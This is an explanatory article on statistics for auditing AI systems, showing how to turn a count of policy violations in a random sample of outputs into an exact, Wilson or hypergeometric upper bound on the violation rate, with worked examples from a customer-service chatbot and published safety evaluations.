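# Bounding an AI System's Policy-Violation Rate from Sampled Audits

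## What does a sampled audit measure?

A sampled audit of an AI system checks a random sample of the system's outputs against a written policy. Auditors sample because a busy system produces more text than anyone can read. Factory inspectors and accountants have long done the same with goods and invoices. The auditor uses the number of violations in the sample to work out how often the system could be breaking the policy overall, usually stated as an upper limit on the violation rate with a confidence level.

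Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot, built on a language model, sends one million replies a month. Company policy forbids it to reveal other customers' personal data. An auditor reads 3,000 of the month's replies, chosen at random, and finds no violations, so this is a clean audit. The conclusions the company can draw depend first on what the auditor counted and what total that count is a share of, and then on arithmetic.

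### A yes-or-no label

A violation is a single output that a judge labels as breaking a given written policy. The label is yes or no, and the judge can be a person, a model or a fixed procedure. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts responses into violating and non-violating in this way. Its privacy rule permits publicly available information about a person but forbids sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address, log-in credentials or a credit-card number. Annotators must apply the policy regardless of their own views, and must judge the response rather than the prompt. So if a customer asks the assistant for a neighbour's address and the assistant refuses, there is no violation.

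The violation rate depends on how the policy is worded, so the same million replies have different rates under the company's rule and the benchmark's. For example, a reply that tells one customer what another ordered last week breaks the company's rule, but it would probably pass under the benchmark's because it hardly threatens anyone's security.

Some judges use more than two grades, so auditors must decide which grades count as violations before they can calculate a rate. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested whether chatbots give medication advice to users who say they intend to treat themselves. They labelled replies safe, "leaky" or unsafe, where a leaky reply discloses relevant drug information without recommending a treatment. Because leaky replies could be counted as either safe or unsafe, they ran their main analyses both ways.

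The judge's labels can also differ from the correct reading of the policy. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the criterion from the judge. For a company policy, the criterion amounts to an expert ruling on whether a response breaks the policy. The judge stands in for the expert and is often imperfect. The auditor sees only the judge's labels, not the expert rulings the audit is meant to capture.

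### A share of what?

The violation rate, p, is the share of outputs in a defined population that break the policy. Until someone defines the population, the rate is undefined. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a statistical analysis starts with the question and the target population, and that neither the data nor the algorithm determines them. An analyst who skips this step can commit "target substitution", which is answering a question that is easier to compute than the one that mattered.

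For an AI system, the definition has to name the outputs it covers, the period, the model version and the trial unit, meaning what counts as one observation. Such a definition can get long in practice, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The study measured 20 kinds of ChatGPT misbehaviour, each as a rate per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply. It used conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, API traffic and anything with a file attached. For GPT-5.4, the measurement window ran from 7 to 21 days after release. Graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

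Changing any of these can change the number:

- **Model version.** Hateful output appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4.
- **Period.** For the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions muddy that comparison.
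- **Outputs covered.** GPT-5.1's 38.0 per 100,000 is 0.038% of ordinary traffic. On a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before, the same model's rate for hateful output was 15.9%, about 400 times as high.

In its system card for a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on a deliberately difficult test set of this kind do not represent average production traffic. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an even narrower population. It defines p for a single fixed prompt that the model answers repeatedly, so only the model's random choice of words varies. This p is valid, but it applies only to that prompt.

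In the running example, p is the share of all replies sent to customers in one calendar month, by one version of the assistant, that reveal another customer's personal data. The definition specifies the version because rates can differ between versions within the same month. Suppose the company switched models halfway through the month, and 100 of the first 500,000 replies and 900 of the second 500,000 broke the policy. The month's rate would be 0.1%, but the old model's rate would be 0.02% and the new model's 0.18%. Even an exact measurement of the month's rate would understate the rate for the model now in use.

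### Replies, conversations and users

Of these choices, the trial unit is probably the easiest to overlook, because people say "one in a thousand" without saying whether they mean replies, conversations or customers. Suppose the million replies make up 200,000 conversations of five replies each, with 50,000 customers, and 500 replies break the policy. A conversation counts as affected if it contains at least one of those 500 replies, and a customer counts as affected if they received at least one.

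| Trial unit | Number in the month | Rate if the 500 violations reach 500 customers, in one conversation each | Rate if they fill 100 conversations with 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 200,000 | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Customer | 50,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

The rate per reply is the same in both cases, while the rate per customer differs by a factor of five. Nobody can convert one rate into another without knowing how the violations bunch together. (The share of customers whose own data leaked would be a further figure again.)

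Gaps of this size occur in real data. Jamil and Schmitt ran 500 scripted conversations, each with three user messages, on each of eight models, for a total of 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies, or about 47.5% of all replies. But 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. An evaluator who checked only first replies would have reported a rate little more than a third of the per-conversation rate.

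For rare events, the gap between per-message and per-user rates can be proportionally wider. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. For signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot, the estimates were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. These are signs of distress in users rather than violations by the model, but the same arithmetic applies to violation rates.

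Which unit to use depends on the decision. A company that must notify everyone who received a stranger's data needs a rate per customer, while an engineer comparing two output filters may prefer a rate per reply. The auditor has to choose the unit before sampling, because a sample of 3,000 replies can't be treated as a sample of 3,000 conversations. Someone who has read one reply from a five-reply conversation has not seen the other four. In the running example, the trial unit is the reply.

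### The binomial model

If the auditor picks one reply at random from the month's million, the chance that it breaks the policy is p. The binomial model describes what happens over many such picks. It assumes n trials, each with the same probability p of a violation, and assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for another. The number of violations in the sample is the count, k. The probability of getting exactly k violations is

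P(k violations) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here pᵏ is the chance that k particular replies all break the policy, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that all the others comply. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n replies are violations. Williams and colleagues use the same model for their counts from ChatGPT.

When an auditor draws 3,000 different replies from a fixed list, each draw slightly changes the odds for the next, because no reply can be drawn twice. The effect is negligible here because the sample is only 0.3% of the list.

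Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 of the month's million replies break the policy. A sample of 3,000 will contain three violations on average. By the formula, the chance of exactly three is about 22%, exactly two also about 22%, exactly one about 15%, and none about 5%. Several auditors could each sample the same month correctly and get different counts.

### Why the observed share is not enough

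The obvious estimate of p is the observed share, k/n. Over many audits it averages out to p, but in a single audit it can be well off, and the share alone doesn't show by how much. An auditor who finds 0 violations in 30 replies and one who finds 0 in 3,000 both get an observed share of 0%, although the second has much stronger evidence that p is low. When k = 0, the binomial formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the probability of each auditor's result for any value of p.

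| True violation rate | Violations in the month | Chance of 0 in 30 | Chance of 0 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 4% | practically nil |
| 1% | 10,000 | 74% | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 97% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99.7% | 74% |

An assistant that leaks personal data 10,000 times a month would pass the small audit, with its sample of 30, about three times in four. Passing the large audit, with its sample of 3,000, all but rules out such an assistant, but one that leaks 100 times a month would still pass about three times in four. A clean result from either audit is not evidence that the rate is zero.

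### Confidence and coverage

The auditor needs a rule for computing a range of rates that fit the count reasonably well. The rule's coverage is how often, over repeated samples, the range contains the true rate. The confidence level, written 1 − α, is the coverage the rule is meant to achieve, and α is the accepted chance that the range misses the true rate. At a confidence level of 95%, α is 0.05.

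An upper confidence bound is correct if it is at or above the true rate. If an audit of 3,000 replies finds no violations, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence is 0.0998%. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and a hundred auditors each draw their own sample of 3,000. About five of them will find no violations and report 0.0998%, just below the true rate. The others will find at least one violation and report a higher bound, which will be correct. The bound is therefore too low about one time in twenty, as intended, and an auditor who finds no violations can't tell from the sample whether this has happened.

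The 95% describes how often the rule's bound covers the true rate over many audits. It is not the probability that the assistant's rate this month is below 0.0998%, because that rate is a fixed number that the bound either covers or does not. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same bound to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, states that the bound is not a posterior probability, meaning a probability for the rate given the data. To calculate a posterior probability, the auditor would also have to specify how likely each rate was before the audit.

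A two-sided interval has a lower and an upper limit, and usually allows half of α for an error on each side. A one-sided upper bound has no lower limit, so it allows all of α for the error of putting the bound below the true rate. The one-sided bound suits an auditor who only needs to know how high the violation rate could be, since a true rate far below the bound is no cause for concern. When an audit finds no violations, the lower limit is zero anyway, so setting aside half of α for it has no benefit.

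The choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval changes the reported figure. For 0 violations in 3,000 at 95% confidence, the one-sided bound is 0.0998%, or about 998 replies a month, while the upper end of the exact two-sided interval is 0.123%, or about 1,229. Both calculations are correct, so a report that gives only "95% confidence" is ambiguous. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided interval and focus mainly on its lower limit, because they want to prove that a model's chance of producing harmful output is at least a certain size. A regulator trying to show that a company had exceeded a permitted rate would also want a lower limit.

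### What the calculation takes for granted

All these figures rest on conditions that the count itself cannot confirm. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which deals with how to report AI evaluations, includes a checklist under which evaluators explain how they chose the sample size, whether their observations are independent or clustered, and how they handled any option to stop early. For the company's audit the conditions are these:

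- **Independent trials:** whether one sampled reply breaks the policy does not change the odds for any other.
- **A representative frame:** the sampling frame, meaning the list or process from which the auditor draws, matches the population that the claim is about.
- **A random draw:** chance alone decides which replies the auditor reads, and every reply in the frame has the same chance of selection.
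- **Correct labels:** the judge marks a reply as a violation when it breaks the policy and only then.
- **A plan fixed in advance:** the auditor settles the policy, the trial unit, the sample size and the confidence level before seeing any labels, and does not stop early or carry on because of what the labels show.

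## How does a count of violations become an upper bound?

Suppose those conditions hold, and the auditor has read n replies and found k violations. The binomial model gives the probability of finding k or fewer violations for any true violation rate. If the true rate were 1%, for instance, an audit of 3,000 replies would find 30 violations on average, and finding two or fewer would be almost impossible. The exact upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals α. The auditor rules out higher rates because they would make such a low count even less likely.

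C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the method in 1934, so many authors call it the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is called "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities directly, while other methods approximate them with a bell curve. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), the two-sided version is by far the most widely used exact interval, and some regulators require exact intervals.

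### The defining equation

The chance of k or fewer violations is the chance of none, plus the chance of exactly one, and so on up to exactly k. Writing u for the upper bound, the equation to solve is

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

The auditor knows n, k and α, so u is the only unknown. As long as k is less than n there is exactly one solution, because the left-hand side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as u rises from 0 to 1. To see why it falls, imagine giving each sampled reply a random number between 0 and 1, and calling the reply a violation if its number is no higher than p. Each reply then has probability p of being a violation, as the binomial model requires. Raising p while the numbers stay put can turn compliant replies into violations but never the reverse, so a count of k or fewer becomes less likely. (If all n replies break the policy, the auditor can't rule out any rate, and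 the bound is 100%.)

The same picture leads to a formula that a spreadsheet can evaluate. There are k or fewer violations precisely when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n random numbers is above p. That number follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The bound is therefore the value that it stays below with probability 1 − α:

u = B(1 − α; k + 1, n − k)

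Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the point below which a share q of the distribution lies. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, uses calculus to prove the link between the binomial and Beta distributions, and computes the bound with BETAINV(1 − α, k + 1, n − k) in Excel or qbeta with the same three arguments in R. An auditor can check a spreadsheet against one of Scholz's examples, in which 12 events in 1,600 trials give a 95% upper bound of 1.212%.

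In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the Beta form to decide whether to accept control software that a supplier has trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). They run the software through independent test episodes with random noise added to its sensors and actions. An episode counts as a failure if the software misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, and they accept the software only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the rate they tolerate. They chose this exact method because the usual textbook interval is unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. That interval adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed share of failures. With no failures, both are zero, so the upper limit is also zero however many episodes were run.

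### A clean audit

When k = 0, only the first term of the sum is left, and the equation takes two steps to solve:

(1 − u)ⁿ = α

1 − u = α^(1/n), so u = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 3,000 clean replies and α = 0.05, α^(1/n) is 0.999002, so the bound is 1 − 0.999002 = 0.000998. This is the earlier figure of 0.0998%, or about 998 violations a month. As a check, if each reply complies with probability 0.999002, the chance that all 3,000 comply is 5%.

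There is a shortcut for mental arithmetic. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln α. When u is small, ln(1 − u) is very nearly −u, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so

u ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. This approximation is always higher than the exact bound. For 3,000 replies with no violations, the rule gives 0.1%. For 30 it gives 10%, against an exact 9.5%, and for 10 it gives 30%, against 25.9%. At other confidence levels, the 3 becomes −ln α, where α is 1 minus the confidence level. This is about 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

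Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983 in the article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Surgeons needed it a decade later, when keyhole operations were spreading and some of them were reporting series with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised readers to keep 3/n in mind whenever they saw a complication rate of zero, provided n was above 30. By that rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can claim, at 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 3%.

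*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact one-sided bound to published sets of safety-test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and no harmful answers on that set would lower the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701. These bounds apply only to prompts like those in the set. Kaur recommends publishing the bound alongside the result, since laboratories already have the data to calculate it.

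*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) follows this practice when counting test runs that exceed a permitted error rate. The study tested a method for deciding when a language model should decline to answer, using 500 runs, each on a fresh random split of the data. Where no run exceeded the permitted rate, the study reports an upper bound of about 0.6% on how often a run would do so. An earlier version of the study had only 50 runs, so a count of zero gave an upper bound of about 6%.

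An upper bound is a poor best guess. If the company multiplied 998 leaks by the cost of a leak, the result would be near a worst case, and a budget based on it could be far too large. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. It recommends a Bayesian calculation instead, which combines the data with prior knowledge. Scholz describes the cruder habit of pretending that the next trial will be the first failure and estimating the rate as 1/(n + 1). For 3,000 clean replies that comes to 0.033%, a third of the 95% bound. This is not an unreasonable estimate, but as an upper bound it has a confidence level of only about 63%.

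### When the audit finds violations

Suppose the auditor finds two violations in the 3,000 replies, an observed rate of 0.067%. To find the upper bound, the auditor can try higher and higher rates until the chance of finding two or fewer violations falls to 5%.

| Possible violation rate | Chance of 2 or fewer violations in 3,000 replies |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | 42% |
| 0.15% | 17% |
| 0.20% | 6.2% |
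| 0.21% | just under 5% |
| 0.30% | 0.6% |

The Beta formula gives an upper bound of 0.2097%, or about 2,097 violations a month, roughly twice the bound for an audit that finds no violations.

With a large sample and a low rate, there is a shortcut for this case too. The binomial chance of exactly k violations is then very close to e^(−μ) × μᵏ/k!, where μ = n × p is the average number of violations per audit. (This is the Poisson approximation.) With two violations and α = 0.05, the defining equation becomes

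e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05

The equation no longer contains the sample size, n. Its solution is μ = 6.30, and dividing by n gives the upper bound for any large sample. Each count of violations has its own value of μ, and the rule of three uses the value for a count of zero.

| Violations found (k) | 95% multiplier (divide by n) | Observed share, n = 3,000 | 95% upper bound, n = 3,000 | Violations a month at the bound |
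|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0% | 0.0998% | 998 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.033% | 0.158% | 1,580 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.067% | 0.210% | 2,097 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.100% | 0.258% | 2,583 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 0.133% | 0.305% | 3,049 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 0.167% | 0.350% | 3,501 |

Finding one violation instead of none raises the bound by more than half. A larger audit can offset this increase, since 4,750 replies with one violation give about the same bound as 3,000 with none. As the count grows, the ratio of the bound to the observed share falls, from nearly five with one violation to about two with five.

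The multipliers slightly overstate the upper bound in small samples. For two violations in 30 replies, the multiplier gives 6.30/30, or 21%, while the exact bound is about 19.5%. Anyone with a spreadsheet may as well use the Beta formula, which gives the exact bound, for every sample size.

Each violation raises the bound abruptly, so the bound does not fall smoothly as the sample grows. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to a single prompt at two settings of its randomness. They saw no harmful answers at the lower setting and four at the higher one, where the interval's limits jumped abruptly. An auditor who stopped reading answers just before such a jump would report a misleadingly low bound, which is one reason to fix the sample size in advance.

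Calculating the upper bound requires the count and the sample size, and published results often lack one or the other. Kaur went through nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one measure of harmful behaviour with an exact numerator and denominator. A reader who sees only "0.1%" can't tell whether it stands for one violation in 1,000, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.47%, or ten in 10,000, which gives about 0.17%.

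### Check whether the figure is one-sided

Many published intervals are two-sided. Their upper ends are higher because they come from the same equation with α/2 in place of α. For an audit with no violations, the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), the formula that Nazeri and colleagues use. At α = 0.05, this is about 3.69/n because ln 0.025 is −3.69, while the one-sided bound is about 3/n. With two violations in 3,000 replies, the two-sided upper end is 0.241% and the one-sided bound is 0.210%.

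Scholz calculates that an auditor who uses the upper end of the two-sided interval needs 23% more trials, all of them clean, to reach the same limit as with a one-sided bound. For the company, that means about 3,694 clean replies instead of 3,000.

One-sided and two-sided bounds are easy to confuse in published results. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts in tests of its Claude 2 model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur gives the exact two-sided 95% interval for the rate per prompt as 0.33% to 3.09%. The one-sided 95% upper bound from the same data is about 2.8%. The 3.09% figure is a one-sided 97.5% bound, so it isn't directly comparable with another laboratory's one-sided 95% bound.

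An auditor whose software produces only two-sided intervals can request a 90% interval and use its upper end as the one-sided 95% bound. The audit plan should state whether the bound will be one-sided or two-sided, because the true coverage can drop below 95% if auditors pick whichever suits the count they got.

### Why coverage never falls below the stated level

The exact bound has a guarantee that approximate methods such as the Wilson interval lack. Whatever the true rate and the sample size, the chance that the bound falls below the true rate is never more than α. The proof is short:

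1. More violations mean a higher bound. At the bound for k violations, the chance of k or fewer is α, so the chance of k + 1 or fewer is above α. It takes a higher rate to bring that down to α.
2. So for a given true rate p, the bound can be too low only when the count is low. Let m be the highest count whose bound is below p. The bound is too low exactly when the audit finds m or fewer violations. (If even a clean audit's bound is at or above p, the bound is never too low.)
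3. If the true rate were equal to the bound for m violations, the chance of finding m or fewer would be α, by definition.
4. The true rate is higher than that, and a higher rate makes low counts less likely. So the chance of finding m or fewer is below α.

The chance that a 95% upper bound falls below the true rate is usually well under 5%, because counts are whole numbers. An audit of 3,000 replies can produce only 3,001 different bounds, the lowest of which are 0.0998%, 0.158% and 0.210%. The true rate will nearly always lie between two of them.

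| True violation rate | Counts that give too low a bound | Chance of such a count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | none | 0% | 100% |
| 0.10% | 0 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.15% | 0 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.16% | 0 or 1 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.20% | 0 or 1 | 1.7% | 98.3% |

When the true rate is between 0.0998% and 0.158%, only a clean audit gives too low a bound. Clean audits become rarer as the true rate rises, so coverage increases. Just above 0.158%, an audit with one violation also gives too low a bound, and coverage drops back to almost exactly 95%. A graph of coverage against the true rate therefore has a sawtooth shape, with its lowest points at the stated 95% level.

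Scholz's simulation shows the same pattern in smaller audits. With 100 trials, the lowest possible 95% bound is 2.951%. When the true rate was 2.9%, none of the bounds from 1,000 simulated audits fell below it. The share of bounds below the true rate was 3.8% when that rate was 3.0%, and 1.7% when it was 4.0%.

With this extra coverage, the bounds are often higher than 95% coverage at the rate in question requires, so a system that complies may need a larger audit to show it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* treats this as a trade-off between exact and approximate methods. Scholz, who has accidents and dangerous defects in mind, regards the extra caution as a bonus. Extra caution also seems the better default for leaks of personal data.

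### Sampling from a short log

An auditor sampling from a fixed log never draws the same reply twice, so each reply read leaves one fewer that could contain an undetected violation. Accounting for this lowers the upper bound noticeably when the sample is a large share of the log.

Say the company tries out the assistant in a small pilot that produces 1,000 replies, and an auditor reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no violations. Let D be the number of violations in the whole log. The sample misses the first of them with probability 700/1,000, since 700 of the 1,000 replies went unread. If it misses that one, it misses the next with probability 699/999, and so on. The chance of missing all D is

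(700/1,000) × (699/999) × (698/998) × … , with D factors

If a log of 1,000 entries contains 8 violations, a random sample of 300 drawn without replacement has a 5.7% chance of including none of them. With 9 violations, the chance falls to 4.0%. If the sample is clean, the log therefore contains at most 8 violations, or 0.8%, at 95% confidence. The binomial bound for 300 clean trials is 0.99%.

The general version uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. From a log of N replies containing D violations, the chance that a sample of n contains exactly k is

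C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

The upper bound is the largest D for which the chance of k or fewer violations is still above α. If the auditor had found one violation among the 300 replies, the upper bound would have been 13 violations in the log, including the one found, or 1.3%, compared with 1.6% from the binomial. The coverage guarantee still holds. Because D is also a whole number, the lowest coverage is usually slightly above the stated level. It is 95.03% in Scholz's example of 40 items drawn from 400.

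When an audit finds no violations, the upper limit on the number that remain in the log depends mostly on the fraction of the log that the auditor has read. If the auditor reads 30% and finds none, the limit is 8 violations whether the log has 1,000 replies or 10,000. If the auditor reads half and finds none, the limit is 4. For the company's monthly audit, the correction only lowers the limit from 998 violations (binomial) to 996 (hypergeometric).

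The hypergeometric bound applies only to claims about the log. Suppose the auditor reads all 1,000 pilot replies and finds no violations. The hypergeometric bound is then zero, and if the labels are correct, the log contains none. But if the company wants to know how often the assistant would leak data under the same conditions in future, the 1,000 replies are only a sample of what it might write, so the binomial bound applies, and it is still 0.3%.

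## When can the Wilson interval replace the exact bound?

The exact bound is often higher than it needs to be, so many statisticians prefer approximate intervals, such as the popular Wilson interval from 1927. These are shorter, and their coverage is close to the stated level on average over different true rates. The Wilson interval can replace the exact method when an auditor wants a two-sided estimate of a rate. It is a poorer substitute when the auditor finds few or no violations and wants a one-sided 95% upper bound, as is usual in an audit for leaked data.

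### Why the textbook interval fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks is the Wald interval:

k/n ± z × √( (k/n) × (1 − k/n) / n )

The square root is the estimated standard error, which measures how far the observed share typically is from the true rate. The multiplier z comes from the bell curve and is 1.960 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

In a clean audit the whole formula comes to zero, whatever the sample size. The same thing happens in AI benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, plotted Wald intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use. Some intervals shrank to nothing and others ran past 0% or 100%. (The CLT of the title is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

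The Wald bound can still be too low when an audit finds a violation. With one violation in 3,000 replies, the one-sided 95% Wald bound is 0.088%. If the company's true rate is 0.1%, about 20% of audits of this size find one violation or none and so give a bound that is too low, although the stated error rate is 5%.

A larger sample can even make coverage worse. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage of the two-sided 95% Wald interval for a true rate of 0.5%. It drops from 94.5% with 591 observations to 79.2% with 592. At 592, the upper end of the interval for a single violation falls just below 0.5%, so the interval misses the true rate in every sample with exactly one violation, about 15% of all samples.

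Textbooks usually warn against using the interval unless a condition holds, such as n × p being at least 5. Brown and colleagues collected these warnings from 11 popular textbooks and found them of little help. Nobody can check a condition on p, because p is unknown. Even when n × p is at least 5, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can fall to 87.5% in large samples.

### How the Wilson interval works

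The Wald interval goes wrong because it estimates the standard error from the observed share. Wilson's method instead takes each candidate rate p in turn and uses the standard error that the count would have if p were true. The auditor keeps every p for which the observed share is within z of these standard errors:

(k/n − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

Statisticians call this comparison the score test, and collecting all the rates that pass it is "inverting" the test. Both sides contain p, so finding the limits means solving a quadratic equation. Its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

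[ k + z²/2 ± z × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

For a clean audit the algebra is short. Setting k = 0 in the inequality gives p² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and multiplying by n gives n × p ≤ z² × (1 − p), so

p ≤ z²/(n + z²)

The upper limit is now above zero, and it falls as the sample grows. When every trial is a violation, the same formula gives the distance from the lower limit to 100%. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, tested whether language models properly close their code blocks in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Under the hardest instructions, some models failed on all 180 prompts of a given type, and the Wilson interval for the failure rate ran from 97.9% to 100%. Its width of 2.1 percentage points is z²/(n + z²) with n = 180. A model with no failures on 180 prompts would have an interval from 0% to 2.1%.

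For the company's clean audit of 3,000 replies, the three methods give these upper limits at 95% confidence:

| Method | One-sided bound | Violations a month | Upper end of two-sided interval | Violations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Wilson | 0.0901% | 901 | 0.128% | 1,279 |
| Exact | 0.0998% | 998 | 0.123% | 1,229 |

The Wilson figure is about 10% below the exact one in the one-sided column and about 4% above it in the two-sided column, so neither method is always stricter. In a large clean audit, the two bounds agree at a one-sided confidence level of about 96.9%, and the Wilson bound is lower than the exact bound below that level and higher above it.

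### The one-sided Wilson bound can be too low too often

If the true rate is just above 0.0901%, every clean audit produces a Wilson bound below it. The chance of a clean audit at this rate is (1 − 0.000901)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 6.7%, which exceeds the accepted error of 5%.

The discrepancy arises because the Wilson interval approximates the violation count with a bell curve. At a true rate of 0.0901%, an audit finds 2.7 violations on average, and a count of zero is 1.645 standard errors below that. A bell curve has 5% of its area below that point. But counts of rare events can't go below zero, so they aren't symmetric about their average, and a clean audit is more likely than the 5% the curve implies.

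The mismatch depends heavily on the confidence level:

| Accepted error (α) | One-sided Wilson bound, 0 in 3,000 | Exact bound, 0 in 3,000 | Chance of a clean audit if the true rate is just above the Wilson bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0547% | 0.0767% | 19.4% |
| 5% | 0.0901% | 0.0998% | 6.7% |
| 2.5% | 0.128% | 0.123% | 2.15% |
| 1% | 0.180% | 0.153% | 0.45% |

At 90% confidence, the true error can be almost twice the stated one. At 97.5% and 99%, the Wilson bound for a clean audit is more conservative than the exact bound. In large samples, the figures in the last column are very close to e^(−z²), so reading more replies hardly changes them. The 95% bound does worse in small samples, where its true error is 7.5% for 30 replies and 9.1% for 10.

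The shortfall remains when the audit finds one or two violations. For one violation in 3,000, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.149% and the exact bound is 0.158%. If the true rate is just above 0.149%, the chance of finding at most one violation is 6.2%. For two violations, the bounds are 0.201% and 0.210%, and the chance of finding at most two is 6.0% if the true rate is just above 0.201%.

These shortfalls occur only when the true rate lies between the Wilson bound and the exact bound for the same count, such as between 0.0901% and 0.0998%. These gaps cover about a sixth of the range from 0.09% to 0.20%. In the rest of that range, the Wilson bound's coverage is above 95% and reaches almost 99%. Average coverage over the whole range is about 97%, so the shortfalls can't be seen from the average alone.

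### Why good two-sided intervals can make bad one-sided bounds

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Jeffreys interval, for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they find that these two and the Agresti–Coull interval perform similarly, and they prefer Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to explain. It is calculated by adding about two imaginary violations and two imaginary compliant replies to the data, then applying the Wald formula. For the company's clean audit, its upper end is 0.154%, well above the exact bound of 0.123%. But Tony Cai, one of Brown's colleagues on that paper, reported in 2005 that the one-sided version of the Wilson interval has systematically biased coverage.

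The two findings are compatible because they concern different errors. A two-sided interval misses when its upper end is too low or its lower end is too high, and its coverage depends only on the total of these two error rates. With a true violation rate of 1% and an audit of 3,000 replies, the upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is too low in about 2.1% of audits, and the lower end is too high in about 3.2%. The total of 5.3% is close to the stated 5% because the two ends differ from 2.5% in opposite directions, which partly offset each other. An auditor who reports only one end doesn't get this offset.

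In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott calculated the coverage of ten one-sided 95% methods for samples of 30, at true rates from 0.1% to 99.9%. They plotted lower limits, but subtracting a lower limit on the compliance rate from 100% gives an upper limit on the violation rate. When the violation rate is low, the Wilson upper bound tends to cover it more than 95% of the time, though the excess is smaller than with the exact bound. The Wilson lower bound covers low rates less than 95% of the time. Liu and Kott preferred two methods that correct for skewness, but the coverage of these fell to about 90% and 88% at worst. Of the ten methods, only the exact one never fell below 95%.

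For an auditor who wants an upper bound on a rare violation, the bias is mostly in the safe direction, though coverage dips to about 93% in an audit of 3,000 replies. The problem is much bigger for a regulator who wants a lower limit. Suppose a regulator samples 3,000 replies, finds one violation and computes a one-sided 95% Wilson lower limit of 0.0074%, or 74 violations a month. If the true rate is just under that, the regulator had a 20% chance of finding at least one violation and so getting a lower limit above the true rate.

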